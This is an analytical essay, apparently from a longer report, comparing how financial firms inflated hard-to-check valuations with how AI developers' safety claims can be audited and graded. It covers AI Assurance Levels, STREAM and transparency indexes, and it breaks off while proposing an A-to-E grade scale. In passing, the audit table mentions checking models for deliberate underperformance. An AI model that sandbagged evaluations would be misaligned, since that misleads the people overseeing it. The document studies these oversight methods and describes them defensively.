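Life insurers can have a legitimate reason to buy such bonds, because they owe money decades ahead and seldom need to sell quickly, so they can earn extra yield on assets that other investors avoid. Sen and Sharma tried to allow for this by comparing changes over time instead of levels, assuming that heavy users did not become better at holding bonds to maturity just when the rules changed. But the rule change coincided with the worst financial crisis in decades, which could have changed the two groups' demand for such bonds differently.

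Oh also questioned whether buying almost all of the bonds in an issue would protect an insurer trying to corner it, because the few bonds left in other hands could still trade and provide a reference price.

The evidence of intent is weaker here than for the inflated values. Nobody has shown that an insurer's managers chose a bond because regulators could not check it. The shift matters even without intent, because it increased the share of insurers' assets for which regulators had no other value to compare with the insurer's own.

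### Corrupting an independent service

Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York investment firm, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that it said held about $3 billion combined. The funds invested heavily in custom derivatives, contracts whose payoffs depended on how much the prices of other assets moved (their volatility). Infinity Q told investors that a Bloomberg service independently valued the contracts using their actual terms.

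In fact, the firm's founder and chief investment officer, James Velissaris, controlled much of what went into the calculation. The Justice Department's *Founder And Former Chief Investment Officer Of Infinity Q Sentenced* describes how he made false entries in Bloomberg's system and secretly altered its code so that it changed or ignored important contract terms. The service then often produced values far too high.

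Some of these values could not have been right. Infinity Q sometimes assigned substantially different values to identical contracts in its mutual fund and its hedge fund, although it had promised investors that a security would have one price in both. Other values could be correct only if volatility were negative, which is mathematically impossible. Anyone with the contracts' true terms and reported values could have noticed, but few people outside the firm had both.

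The auditor selected some of the contracts and valued them itself rather than just accepting the service's numbers. But Velissaris gave it term sheets, the documents setting out each contract's terms, that he had altered to match his manipulations. Using these false terms, the auditor arrived at values similar to Infinity Q's and confirmed that Infinity Q's were reasonable. It had calculated the values independently of Infinity Q but relied on Velissaris for the contract terms. Getting the term sheets directly from the banks on the other side of the contracts would probably have exposed the fraud.

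The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged that Velissaris had overvalued the funds' assets by more than $1 billion and collected over $26 million in profit distributions. It also alleged that at times during the pandemic the funds were worth half of what investors had been told. When the agency opened an inquiry in May 2020, Velissaris responded by altering documents and inventing notes of valuation committee meetings. The scheme collapsed in February 2021. Infinity Q sold the contracts for hundreds of millions of dollars less than their reported values.

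Federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York brought the criminal case. In 2023 a judge sentenced Velissaris to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release, and he agreed to forfeit about $22 million. The forged contracts and invented meeting notes leave no doubt about his intent, since a bad valuation model or an optimistic assumption might explain only the high values.

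The case also shows that intent is much harder to prove than a pattern. Investigators had the altered code and the falsified documents. Studies of insurers rely on the values that companies chose to report, so they could not detect any such forgery.

### The private-credit disputes of 2026

The most recent disputes are about private credit, which is lending to companies through investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Fund managers estimate the loans' values, called marks, and a manager whose fee is a percentage of the fund's assets earns more when the marks are high.

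Romero (2026), in *Investors sue Blue Owl advisor, allege inflated marks drove windfall fees*, reported that on 18 June two stockholders sued an adviser owned by the investment manager Blue Owl, alleging that it inflated the value of technology loans and so collected $276 million in fees. In October, DiMauro (2026), in *The worry hanging over private credit*, reported that investors were accusing some of Wall Street's biggest names of inflating valuations.

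These are accusations by people who stand to gain if they are right, not findings by a court or a regulator. The Blue Owl suit may not settle whether anyone intended to deceive, because the stockholders sued under section 36(b) of the Investment Company Act, which concerns advisers' fees and does not require proof of personal misconduct.

The SEC's staff has not endorsed the accusations either. On 28 September two senior officials reminded managers, boards and auditors of the existing rules on valuing private assets, as WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026) explains. The reminder suggests that officials are concerned, but it is not evidence that any particular valuation is wrong.

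A lenient credit rating on a privately bought bond can make an insurer's finances look better than they are, much as a high valuation can, because the rating determines how much capital the insurer must hold against the bond. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that privately rated bonds were more likely to suffer credit impairments than public bonds with equivalent ratings. They estimated that US life insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital to make up the difference.

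The rating agencies reject this. Rosanes reports in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* that Kroll Bond Rating Agency, which issues such ratings, considers the method flawed and both the risks and the effect on the industry overstated. Morningstar, which also rates bonds, told The Royal Gazette that the paper contained "egregious errors and assumptions" and did not allow for differences between rating firms. Both agencies have a commercial interest in the answer, but Morningstar's point about differences is fair, because an average across all the firms could be correct and still misrepresent the careful ones.

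The Columbia comparison has an advantage over the studies of insurers' marks because it tests ratings against what later happened to the bonds. If privately rated bonds continue to be impaired more often than public bonds with the same ratings, the agencies' defence will be harder to maintain. Even then, the record would not show whether the agencies had been lenient to win business or had honestly misjudged the borrowers.

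## How auditors and regulators responded to gamed valuations

Regulators have responded to doubtful valuations mainly by tightening the checks on them. US auditors follow a newer standard for testing estimates, fund boards must have their valuation methods tested, and banks face limits on what they can gain from their own models. Companies still use their own judgement under all of these measures, and there is limited evidence that the measures reduced misreporting. The best evidence suggests that supervision helps when the supervisor has a second value to compare with the company's.

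### How auditors test an estimate

An auditor who signs off a bank's accounts must decide whether to believe values that only the bank has calculated. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for this work and inspects the firms that do it. It adopted its current standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, in December 2018, in response to a general problem rather than a single scandal. Estimates had "proven challenging for auditors", according to the project history in the PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements*.

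AS 2501 allows three approaches, which an auditor can combine. The hypothetical loan from the earlier example shows how they differ. The bank valued that loan at $95.0 million, using its own estimate of a 7% spread over government bonds.

The auditor can test the bank's process by checking the loan's payments against the contract and the government bond yield against the market, and by considering whether discounted cash flow is a suitable method. Then it must judge whether the bank had a reasonable basis for choosing 7%. The spread is unobservable and open to bias, and a small change in it moves the result a lot. The standard directs auditors to assumptions with any of these traits.

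The auditor can instead build an independent estimate. If it considers any spread from 6% to 8% reasonable, the loan is worth between $92.7 million and $97.5 million, and the bank's figure passes. If the bank had reported $99 million, the auditor would have to treat the $1.5 million above the top of the range as a misstatement. A wide enough range would let almost anything pass, so the standard requires the auditor to include only reasonable outcomes and to support the range with evidence.

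Finally, the auditor can examine later events. If the bank sells the loan for $91 million in February, that price is evidence of the loan's value on 31 December. A later sale is weaker evidence, because the borrower's circumstances or the market are more likely to have changed.

An auditor's own estimate protects against inflated inputs only to the extent that its data is independent of the company. Infinity Q's auditor did its own calculation but used forged contract terms. AS 2501 requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of any company data they use, though a test that relies on the company's other records could miss a careful forgery.

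The standard also covers values from outside pricing services. The auditor must consider whether the service has experience with that type of asset, whether its method fits the accounting rules, and whether the company's management can influence it. If the service based its price on trades in similar assets, the auditor must examine how it chose them. If there were no recent trades, the auditor must assess the service's method and inputs much as it would the company's own. The auditor can do less when several services routinely price the asset, their prices roughly agree, and recent trades and observable inputs support them. A broker's quote carries the most weight when it is a timely, binding offer from an unaffiliated firm that trades in such assets.

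If a company has changed its data source since the previous year, the standard requires the auditor to evaluate whether the change was appropriate. This could expose opinion shopping, such as dropping a pricing service because its values were low. But the standard does not explicitly require the auditor to get the old service's current value, which would be the most revealing figure to compare with the new one.

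AS 2501 took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020, and at first it seems to have changed little. For *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022), PCAOB staff surveyed 17 audit firms and interviewed 31 of their partners. About a third of the firms reported that the standard, together with a companion standard on the use of specialists, had improved their work. Most of the partners estimated the extra time at under 1% of audit hours, and none had raised fees. Firms that noticed little effect generally said they already worked this way. The staff deliberately chose audits with complex estimates, where the standard should have mattered most, so the typical effect was probably even smaller.

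### What inspections of audits have found

PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. The most serious of their common findings is that an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Across all inspected firms, the share of reviewed audits with this fault fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms* (2025).

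These rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones, but the rate for randomly chosen audits is still high. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the expected share of audits without enough supporting evidence as 37% for those inspectors chose for their risk and 19% for those they chose at random.

Investment securities were among the areas with the most audit faults in 2024. Some audit teams did not test the assumptions behind a valuation. In reviews of long-lived assets and goodwill, some only read the company's own memorandums. The staff warn that auditors can anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

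PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) describes inspections of firms that audit smaller companies, where some auditors had only asked managers questions or redone the arithmetic. For the invented loan, redoing the arithmetic would confirm that a 10% discount rate gives $95.0 million, but it would not show whether 10% was the right rate.

The latest results, which the PCAOB published in August 2026, are much better. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits that lacked sufficient evidence:

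| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

At BDO and Grant Thornton, testing an estimate was still among the most common faults in 2025.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a commentator suspects that the inspectors became more lenient. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year, while the earlier trend implied 14% to 17%. The commentator estimates the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four firms' reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart,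 though they had all had the same date the year before. Firms can contest draft findings in private, and the commentator thinks the board may have removed some, but concedes that this is speculation.

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, sees the decline as real progress. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), it also cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

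The 1-in-14,000 figure rules out luck, but better audits, gentler inspections or a change in which audits the inspectors picked could each have produced the same drop. The draft reports would help to show the cause, but US law keeps them confidential. So an investor who wants to know whether auditors now test valuations properly has to trust the inspectors, even though the inspectors' reports were supposed to spare investors from having to trust auditors in much the same way.

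### What fund boards must do

In December 2020 the SEC adopted Rule 2a-5, which sets out what the board of a mutual fund or other regulated fund must do to determine an asset's fair value in good faith. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the board must manage valuation risks, including conflicts of interest. It must also apply its chosen methods consistently and have them tested for accuracy. If it uses pricing services, it must approve and monitor them, and challenge their prices where appropriate.

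A fund still has these duties when it buys prices from an outside service. The law firm Sullivan & Worcester explains in *SEC Adopts New Valuation Rule under the 1940 Act* that a pricing service's estimate does not by itself count as a market quotation, so the fund must still determine the value.

The rule lets each fund choose its testing method. A common choice is backtesting, which Private Funds CFO's *Backtesting to satisfy SEC valuation rule* describes as comparing an asset's sale price with the value the fund had given it. If a fund valued a loan at $95 million and soon sold it for $91 million, its valuation was about 4% too high. A single error means little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest bias. Backtesting works only for assets that funds sell, though, so a fund can avoid an embarrassing result by keeping the loans it has valued least accurately.

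The rule lets a fund's board assign valuation to the fund's investment adviser, and most boards do. The adviser must report to the board every quarter, assess its own process every year, and disclose serious errors within five business days. The managers who pick the fund's investments may not set or substantially influence the values of those investments, which is what the chief investment officer did at Infinity Q.

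This separation is useful, but both groups still work for a firm whose fees often rise with the fund's value. The rule also does not cover private funds such as hedge funds.

### Limits on banks' models

Bank traders often put the first value on the assets they hold, and their bonuses may depend on it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, therefore expects staff outside the trading desk to check prices and model inputs against outside evidence at least once a month, a process called independent price verification. For an interest-rate swap, they can compare the rates in the valuation model with market quotes. For a loan that never trades, they may find one broker's quote or nothing, which leaves them without an independent value even though they are independent of the trader.

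Regulators address some of the remaining doubt by requiring banks to deduct it from their capital. Under the EU's prudent valuation rules, a large bank must estimate a cautious value for each position, a price at which it is 90% confident it could sell. It subtracts the gap between fair value and cautious value from its capital, after an allowance for diversification across positions. If the cautious value of the invented loan is $90.4 million, the gap is $4.6 million. The bank's accounts still show $95.0 million, but its regulatory capital falls by up to $4.6 million. This makes hard-to-value assets more expensive to hold, which should discourage banks from accumulating them. However, the bank's own staff usually estimate the cautious value too, which weakens the safeguard.

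Banks also use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. These models estimate how likely borrowers are to default and are separate from the valuation models that produce fair values, but banks can game them in similar ways. Sen and Sharma cite a 2014 study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, which found that model-based capital rules allowed banks to under-report the probability of default.

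The Basel Committee's output floor, which it agreed in December 2017, caps the benefit. It works on risk-weighted assets, a total in which each asset counts for more or less according to its risk:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal-model total) and (72.5% × standardised total)

The standardised total comes from a formula that regulators set. A bank's minimum capital is 8% of its risk-weighted assets, before various additions. Suppose the standardised total for a hypothetical bank is $100 billion, so that the floor is $72.5 billion:

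| Internal-model total | Minimum capital without the floor | Minimum capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $60 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $40 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

Once a bank's models have cut the total by 27.5%, a more favorable model doesn't benefit the bank. But the floor applies to the whole bank, so a favorable model for one portfolio can still benefit it if the models for other portfolios are conservative. The floor also doesn't correct fair values, so a bank that overstates the value of a loan still overstates its capital.

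The EU is phasing the floor in. It started at 50% in January 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer. At 55%, the bank in the second row of the table would still need only $4.8 billion.

In July 2023, US regulators proposed a version of the Basel package that would have ended the use of internal models for credit risk. Banks fought it, and the regulators began to rewrite it in 2024 but had not adopted a final version by the end of 2025. Large US banks still face an older limit under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which stops them from using internal models to get below the capital that the generally applicable rules require. This is in effect a floor of 100% of the standardised requirement, though the US standardised formula differs from Basel's.

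### Enforcement in 2026

On 25 February 2026 the SEC penalised Madison Capital, an adviser that made loans to mid-sized companies and sold portions of them to funds it managed. The order, *In the Matter of Madison Capital Funding LLC* (2026), concerns 143 sales between March and May 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting credit markets. Madison had told investors that the funds would pay fair market value, but it charged the funds the loans' face value minus part of the original fee, as it had before the pandemic.

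On 11 March 2020, Madison warned investors that spreads might widen. It increased its monitoring of borrowers and checked its internal credit ratings the day before each sale, but it did not work out how the change in the market had affected the loans' prices.

The funds had an outside agent to review and approve the sales. Madison certified to the agent that the price of each sale was fair in current market conditions. The agent relied on these certificates because its contract did not require it to value the loans. The accounting firm BDO points out in *SEC Enforcement* that an independent review is not an independent valuation. An investor who read that an independent party had consented to every sale could easily have missed the difference.

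All but one of the loans have since stayed current or been repaid in full. That did not help Madison, because a loan that is eventually repaid in full could still have been worth less than face value in April 2020, when buyers were demanding higher returns. The SEC penalised Madison for failing to determine the effect of the disruption, so it did not have to show that any particular price was wrong, and negligence was enough to establish the violations. In 2021, after SEC examiners raised the problem, Madison repaid the funds about $5 million plus interest. It later accepted a censure and a $900,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

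The order came almost six years after the sales, so it did little for investors who needed reliable values at the time. National Law Review's *A Recipe for a Settlement* (2026) describes the order as one of the few against a private fund adviser under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins.

The SEC's staff followed on 28 September with their reminder about the existing rules. They described the importance of regularly comparing valuation model results with market evidence, such as comparable transactions and the prices of similar public assets. WilmerHale takes this to mean that funds should be ready to show why their process gives reasonable results, not merely that they have one. The statement cites the growth of private credit held by registered funds as a reason for the attention. These holdings rose from about $170 billion in December 2020 to $270 billion five years later.

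A week later, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been visiting large banks to examine their loans to private credit firms. The review covers how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and others value those loans, the banks' total exposure, and the quality of the collateral. Bank supervisors can demand records that investors never see, so the review could uncover more than the lawsuits have.

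### The industry's defence

Fund managers and valuation firms argue that critics mistake judgement for manipulation. Writing for the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, Nagler (2026) argues in *Valuation Governance Considerations for Private Credit Assets in Regulated Funds* that valuing loans that do not trade takes expert judgement, and that a flexible rule suits the variety of assets better than a rigid one. Fund managers have long experience with such estimates, and they mostly keep hard-to-value assets out of funds that let investors withdraw money daily. At the end of 2025, Level 3 assets made up less than 1% of the assets of mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, compared with 54% for interval funds, which typically buy back shares only once a quarter.

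Houlihan Lokey, which values private assets, adds in *Understanding Fair Value in Private Credit* (2026) that these judgements take place within a governance system "refined over decades". When a value turns out badly, it wants people to examine the whole process before blaming one participant.

The industry is right that judgement is unavoidable, since even the auditor's independent estimate of the invented loan depends on someone choosing a spread. Its claim that the judgement is well governed is harder to accept on the evidence offered. Nagler writes that Rule 2a-5 largely codified what funds were already doing, which is reassuring about their habits but also implies that the rule changed little. Madison had a written valuation policy, a rating system and an outside reviewer, and none of them produced a new value when the market moved.

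Backtests, which compare sale prices with earlier valuations, would be better evidence. Rule 2a-5 already requires advisers to give boards a summary of their test results every year, but it does not require them to show investors. If the values are as sound as the industry believes, publishing the backtests would be an easy way to prove it, at least for the assets that funds sell.

### Whether disclosure and supervision helped

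FASB expanded the disclosures for Level 3 assets in 2011, which let researchers test whether disclosing inputs makes a difference. In *Level 3 Fair Value Measurement and Systemic Risk*, Liao, Ott and colleagues (2022) studied 263 US bank holding companies from 2010 to 2013. They suspected that banks were using Level 3 values to delay reporting losses. Banks often take short-term loans against securities, so a large loss revealed all at once can cut off their funding, force them to sell assets and push down prices for other banks.

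Before the change, banks with more Level 3 assets later recorded more losses on their securities and contributed more to the risk of the whole banking system. Both links weakened after the change. The new requirements did not affect Level 2 disclosures, so Liao and colleagues used Level 2 assets as a comparison group, which helps rule out a general improvement in the economy as the explanation. The reduction in risk was much larger among banks that gave clear figures for their inputs than among those that complied vaguely.

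This fits Robinson and colleagues' earlier finding that banks near their capital targets exaggerated less after the disclosures expanded. But banks that choose to publish clear figures may be better run in other ways, and the study covers a fairly calm period. It also measures risk and later losses, so honest valuation can only be inferred.

The evidence on supervision comes from the life insurers of 2008. US states supervise insurers separately and with very different resources. Sen and Sharma counted an average of 0.27 financial examiners and analysts per insurer, about one for every four companies. The best-staffed tenth of states had at least 0.56 per insurer, and the worst-staffed tenth had no more than 0.07. About half of the states carried out only routine examinations, which typically happen every three to five years.

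Sen and Sharma compared these resources with the gap between internally valued bonds and others in each state. For bonds with several owners, closer supervision was linked to less misreporting, whether supervision was measured by examiners, discretionary examinations or budgets per insurer. For bonds with a single owner in the state, none of the three measures had a detectable link to misreporting. With only 43 states to compare, other differences between them could explain part of the pattern, but it is harder to explain why those differences would matter only for bonds with more than one owner.

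Supervisors already had much of the evidence. Most of the disagreement over the value of internally modelled bonds was between insurers that reported to the same state, so a supervisor could have found it by sorting its own filings by bond. Some of the single-owner bonds could also have been compared, because Sen and Sharma counted owners within each state, and some of those bonds probably had another owner in a different state that had filed a different value.

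## Existing schemes for rating AI safety evidence

Accountants assign a Level to each asset value. In AI safety, most rating schemes apply to something larger than a single claim, such as an audit, a published report or a whole company, but two papers from 2026 rate individual claims.

The underlying idea goes back at least to 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report published that year by the policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, argued that developers should make claims specific enough for outsiders to test against evidence. It also proposed ways to help outsiders test these claims, including third-party audits and better records of how developers build their systems.

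### Audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) returns to the proposal for audits and ranks audits of AI companies on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Assurance is how much confidence an auditor's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. AAL-1 is the weakest level, unlike Level 1 in fair value accounting, which has the best evidence behind it. A high AAL doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could establish with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

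| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside use of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable now; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents and decision records | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; checking for deliberate underperformance; wider interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
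| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any staff member, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; short-notice inspections | Hardware checks; several separate audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

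Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, an auditor tests the model for a few weeks and reports finding no evidence of the ability. The auditor would probably notice if the model readily wrote working attack code, but could miss an ability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. The auditor also accepts most of what the company says without verifying it.

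At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the developer's tests, which should expose cherry-picked results. It also verifies that the model it examined is the one customers use. Readers of Anthropic's cards can't tell how closely the tested copy resembles the released model, so this check would help them. An AAL-3 auditor can look anywhere in the company, and an AAL-4 auditor assumes the company may be trying hard to deceive it.

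The two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and negligence, but Brundage and colleagues consider them "less likely to be able to detect fraud". Even at AAL-2, the auditor assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving it. Infinity Q's auditor made much the same assumption when it accepted the founder's term sheets. In January, the best existing practice reached only AAL-1.

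An auditor can also be right about what it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the auditor may examine the best-behaved product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company may loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. Similarly, an AAL describes a whole audit rather than individual claims, so a company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit even if the auditor never sampled the evidence for a particular sentence in its system card.

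Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher Levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. This calls for some caution about the forecasts, but it is not a reason to dismiss the Levels, because the paper explains what each kind of audit would miss.

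### Reports

Most readers have only the system card as evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a standard for judging how well such a report describes its benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. To score well, a developer must state details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, and which results would have led it to a different conclusion. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test. A report gets partial credit for the minimum details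 and full credit if it adds most of the rest.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM for their comparison of three reports from spring 2025:

| Model | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for long-form questions on biological risk |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

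They then combined the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports. This composite at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight, so developers could improve considerably just by copying one another. No report even partly met the other seven, which included providing example questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

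Missing details can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (The comparison is a little generous to the model, because on one test the experts had faced a harder format.)

All three raters helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could score the reports differently. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so typical ones were probably worse. All three reports also came out before STREAM, so the scores are a poor guide to the cards of 2026. Some of the gaps persist, though. For example, Anthropic did not state what would falsify its CB-2 verdict in September.

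STREAM rates the description of a test, not the test itself, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test thoroughly. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues sensibly want the developer to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. But Reed and colleagues, following STREAM's guidance, gave details confirmed in this way the same credit as published ones, so a score doesn't show how much of the credited information is public.

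STREAM's criteria also don't cover who paid the testers. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for this kind of context, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. They applied it to 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, and scored each component from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive):

| Component | Average score |
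|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: how testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. The lowest scores were for the information a reader needs to judge a tester's independence. Outside testers did no better on this. Every report in the sample by METR, Apollo Research or a government AI institute scored zero on integrity. METR's account of its terms with Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 suggests that practice has since improved, at least at METR.

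Like STREAM, audit cards reward disclosure rather than good conduct. A report would earn full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the work and justified this.

### Companies

Indexes combine many facts about a developer into one score or grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024.

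Wan and colleagues interpret the fall in the average score as a decline in transparency. Some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed before. But only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged from 2024, the new ones were often stricter, and the mix of companies also changed, so the fall is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed.

The most relevant indicators concern reproducibility. Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if the company had released the code and prompts that an outsider would need.

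| What the evaluations measured | Companies that published results | Companies with reproducible evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | 3 of 13 | None |

On this strict test, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a reproducible evaluation of any kind, though both published results on risks and safeguards. The finding covers the companies' main models as of May 2025. It applies to each company's evaluations as a group, so it doesn't distinguish claims that anyone could check from claims that nobody could.

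The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and broader. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

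The Future of Life Institute's overall grade for a company hides large differences between areas. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information, a C+ for assessing risks and a D+ for "existential safety". Outsiders also can't reconstruct the grades, because the institute lets reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit and keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can examine much of the evidence but must trust the reviewers' judgement, much as they must trust a developer's own safety verdict, although the reviewers are independent of the companies.

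*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and reasoning for each of its 780 scores, which makes them easier to challenge. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

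### Single claims

Two workshop papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) come closest to treating claims the way accountants treat assets. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It uses a six-field reproducibility rubric to judge whether an outsider could validate each claim from the information released with it. Only about 13 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what was needed to check the result.

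Chaudhury describes the work as a proof of concept, and the sample is small, with about five claims per developer. Even a random sample of 61 claims would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Raters can also disagree about whether a claim passes. Pairs of raters scoring companies for the transparency index initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or about one in ten. A similar rate here would put about six of the 61 claims in doubt, a large number when only 13 passed.

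In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with principles from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, at 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

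Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of all claims that were well supported. The range for safety claims alone would be wider, because there are fewer of them. Such a range accounts for sampling error, but not for how another rater might have scored the claims. The mix of sources also makes the result hard to apply to any one group. Hugging Face hosts models from both large companies and individual hobbyists, while the Stanford project tests models that other organisations built.

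The 21% and the 26.3% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that safety claims are more verifiable in one set of documents than in the other. Chaudhury studied developers' public disclosures and counted claims that an outsider could validate from the released material. Mahule drew largely on a model-sharing site and counted claims that reached the top of a scale of support. A claim could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a rater might well call Anthropic's RNA result for Mythos 5.1 well supported, though outsiders can't validate it without the sequences.

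*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) offers templates for reviewing the claims in release documents and tracing them to their evidence.

None of these schemes would give a claim a rank that shows both who could check it and who has. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio could have checked that figure but ran a harder version of the test instead. STREAM can rate OpenAI's description of the test, an index can grade OpenAI, an AAL can rank an audit of the company, and Chaudhury's rubric can assess the material released with the claim.

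## A five-grade scale for AI safety claims

A safety claim can receive a grade from A to E, depending on how far people outside the company can check its evidence. This new scale adapts a rule from accounting, but no developer, auditor or regulator has adopted it. Its grades are separate from AI Assurance Levels, which rank whole audits.

A grade describes the evidence for a claim, not the safety of the model. A Grade E claim may be true, just as a Level 3 value may be right, and a Grade A claim may turn out to be false when someone reruns the test. The grade also leaves open whether the test is valid. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) proposes separate rankings of AI evidence for internal and external validity, which would answer a different question. (The labels E3 and E4 in that paper have nothing to do with Grade E.)

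### The five grades

| Grade | Who ran or checked the evaluation | What must be public |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone with ordinary access can rerun it | Tasks, prompts, settings and scoring method, and a model version that ordinary customers can use |
| B | An outside body ran its own evaluation, which the public cannot rerun | The result, published by that body |
| C | The developer ran it, and an outside body checked the underlying evidence or reran a sample | The outside body's account of what it checked and found |
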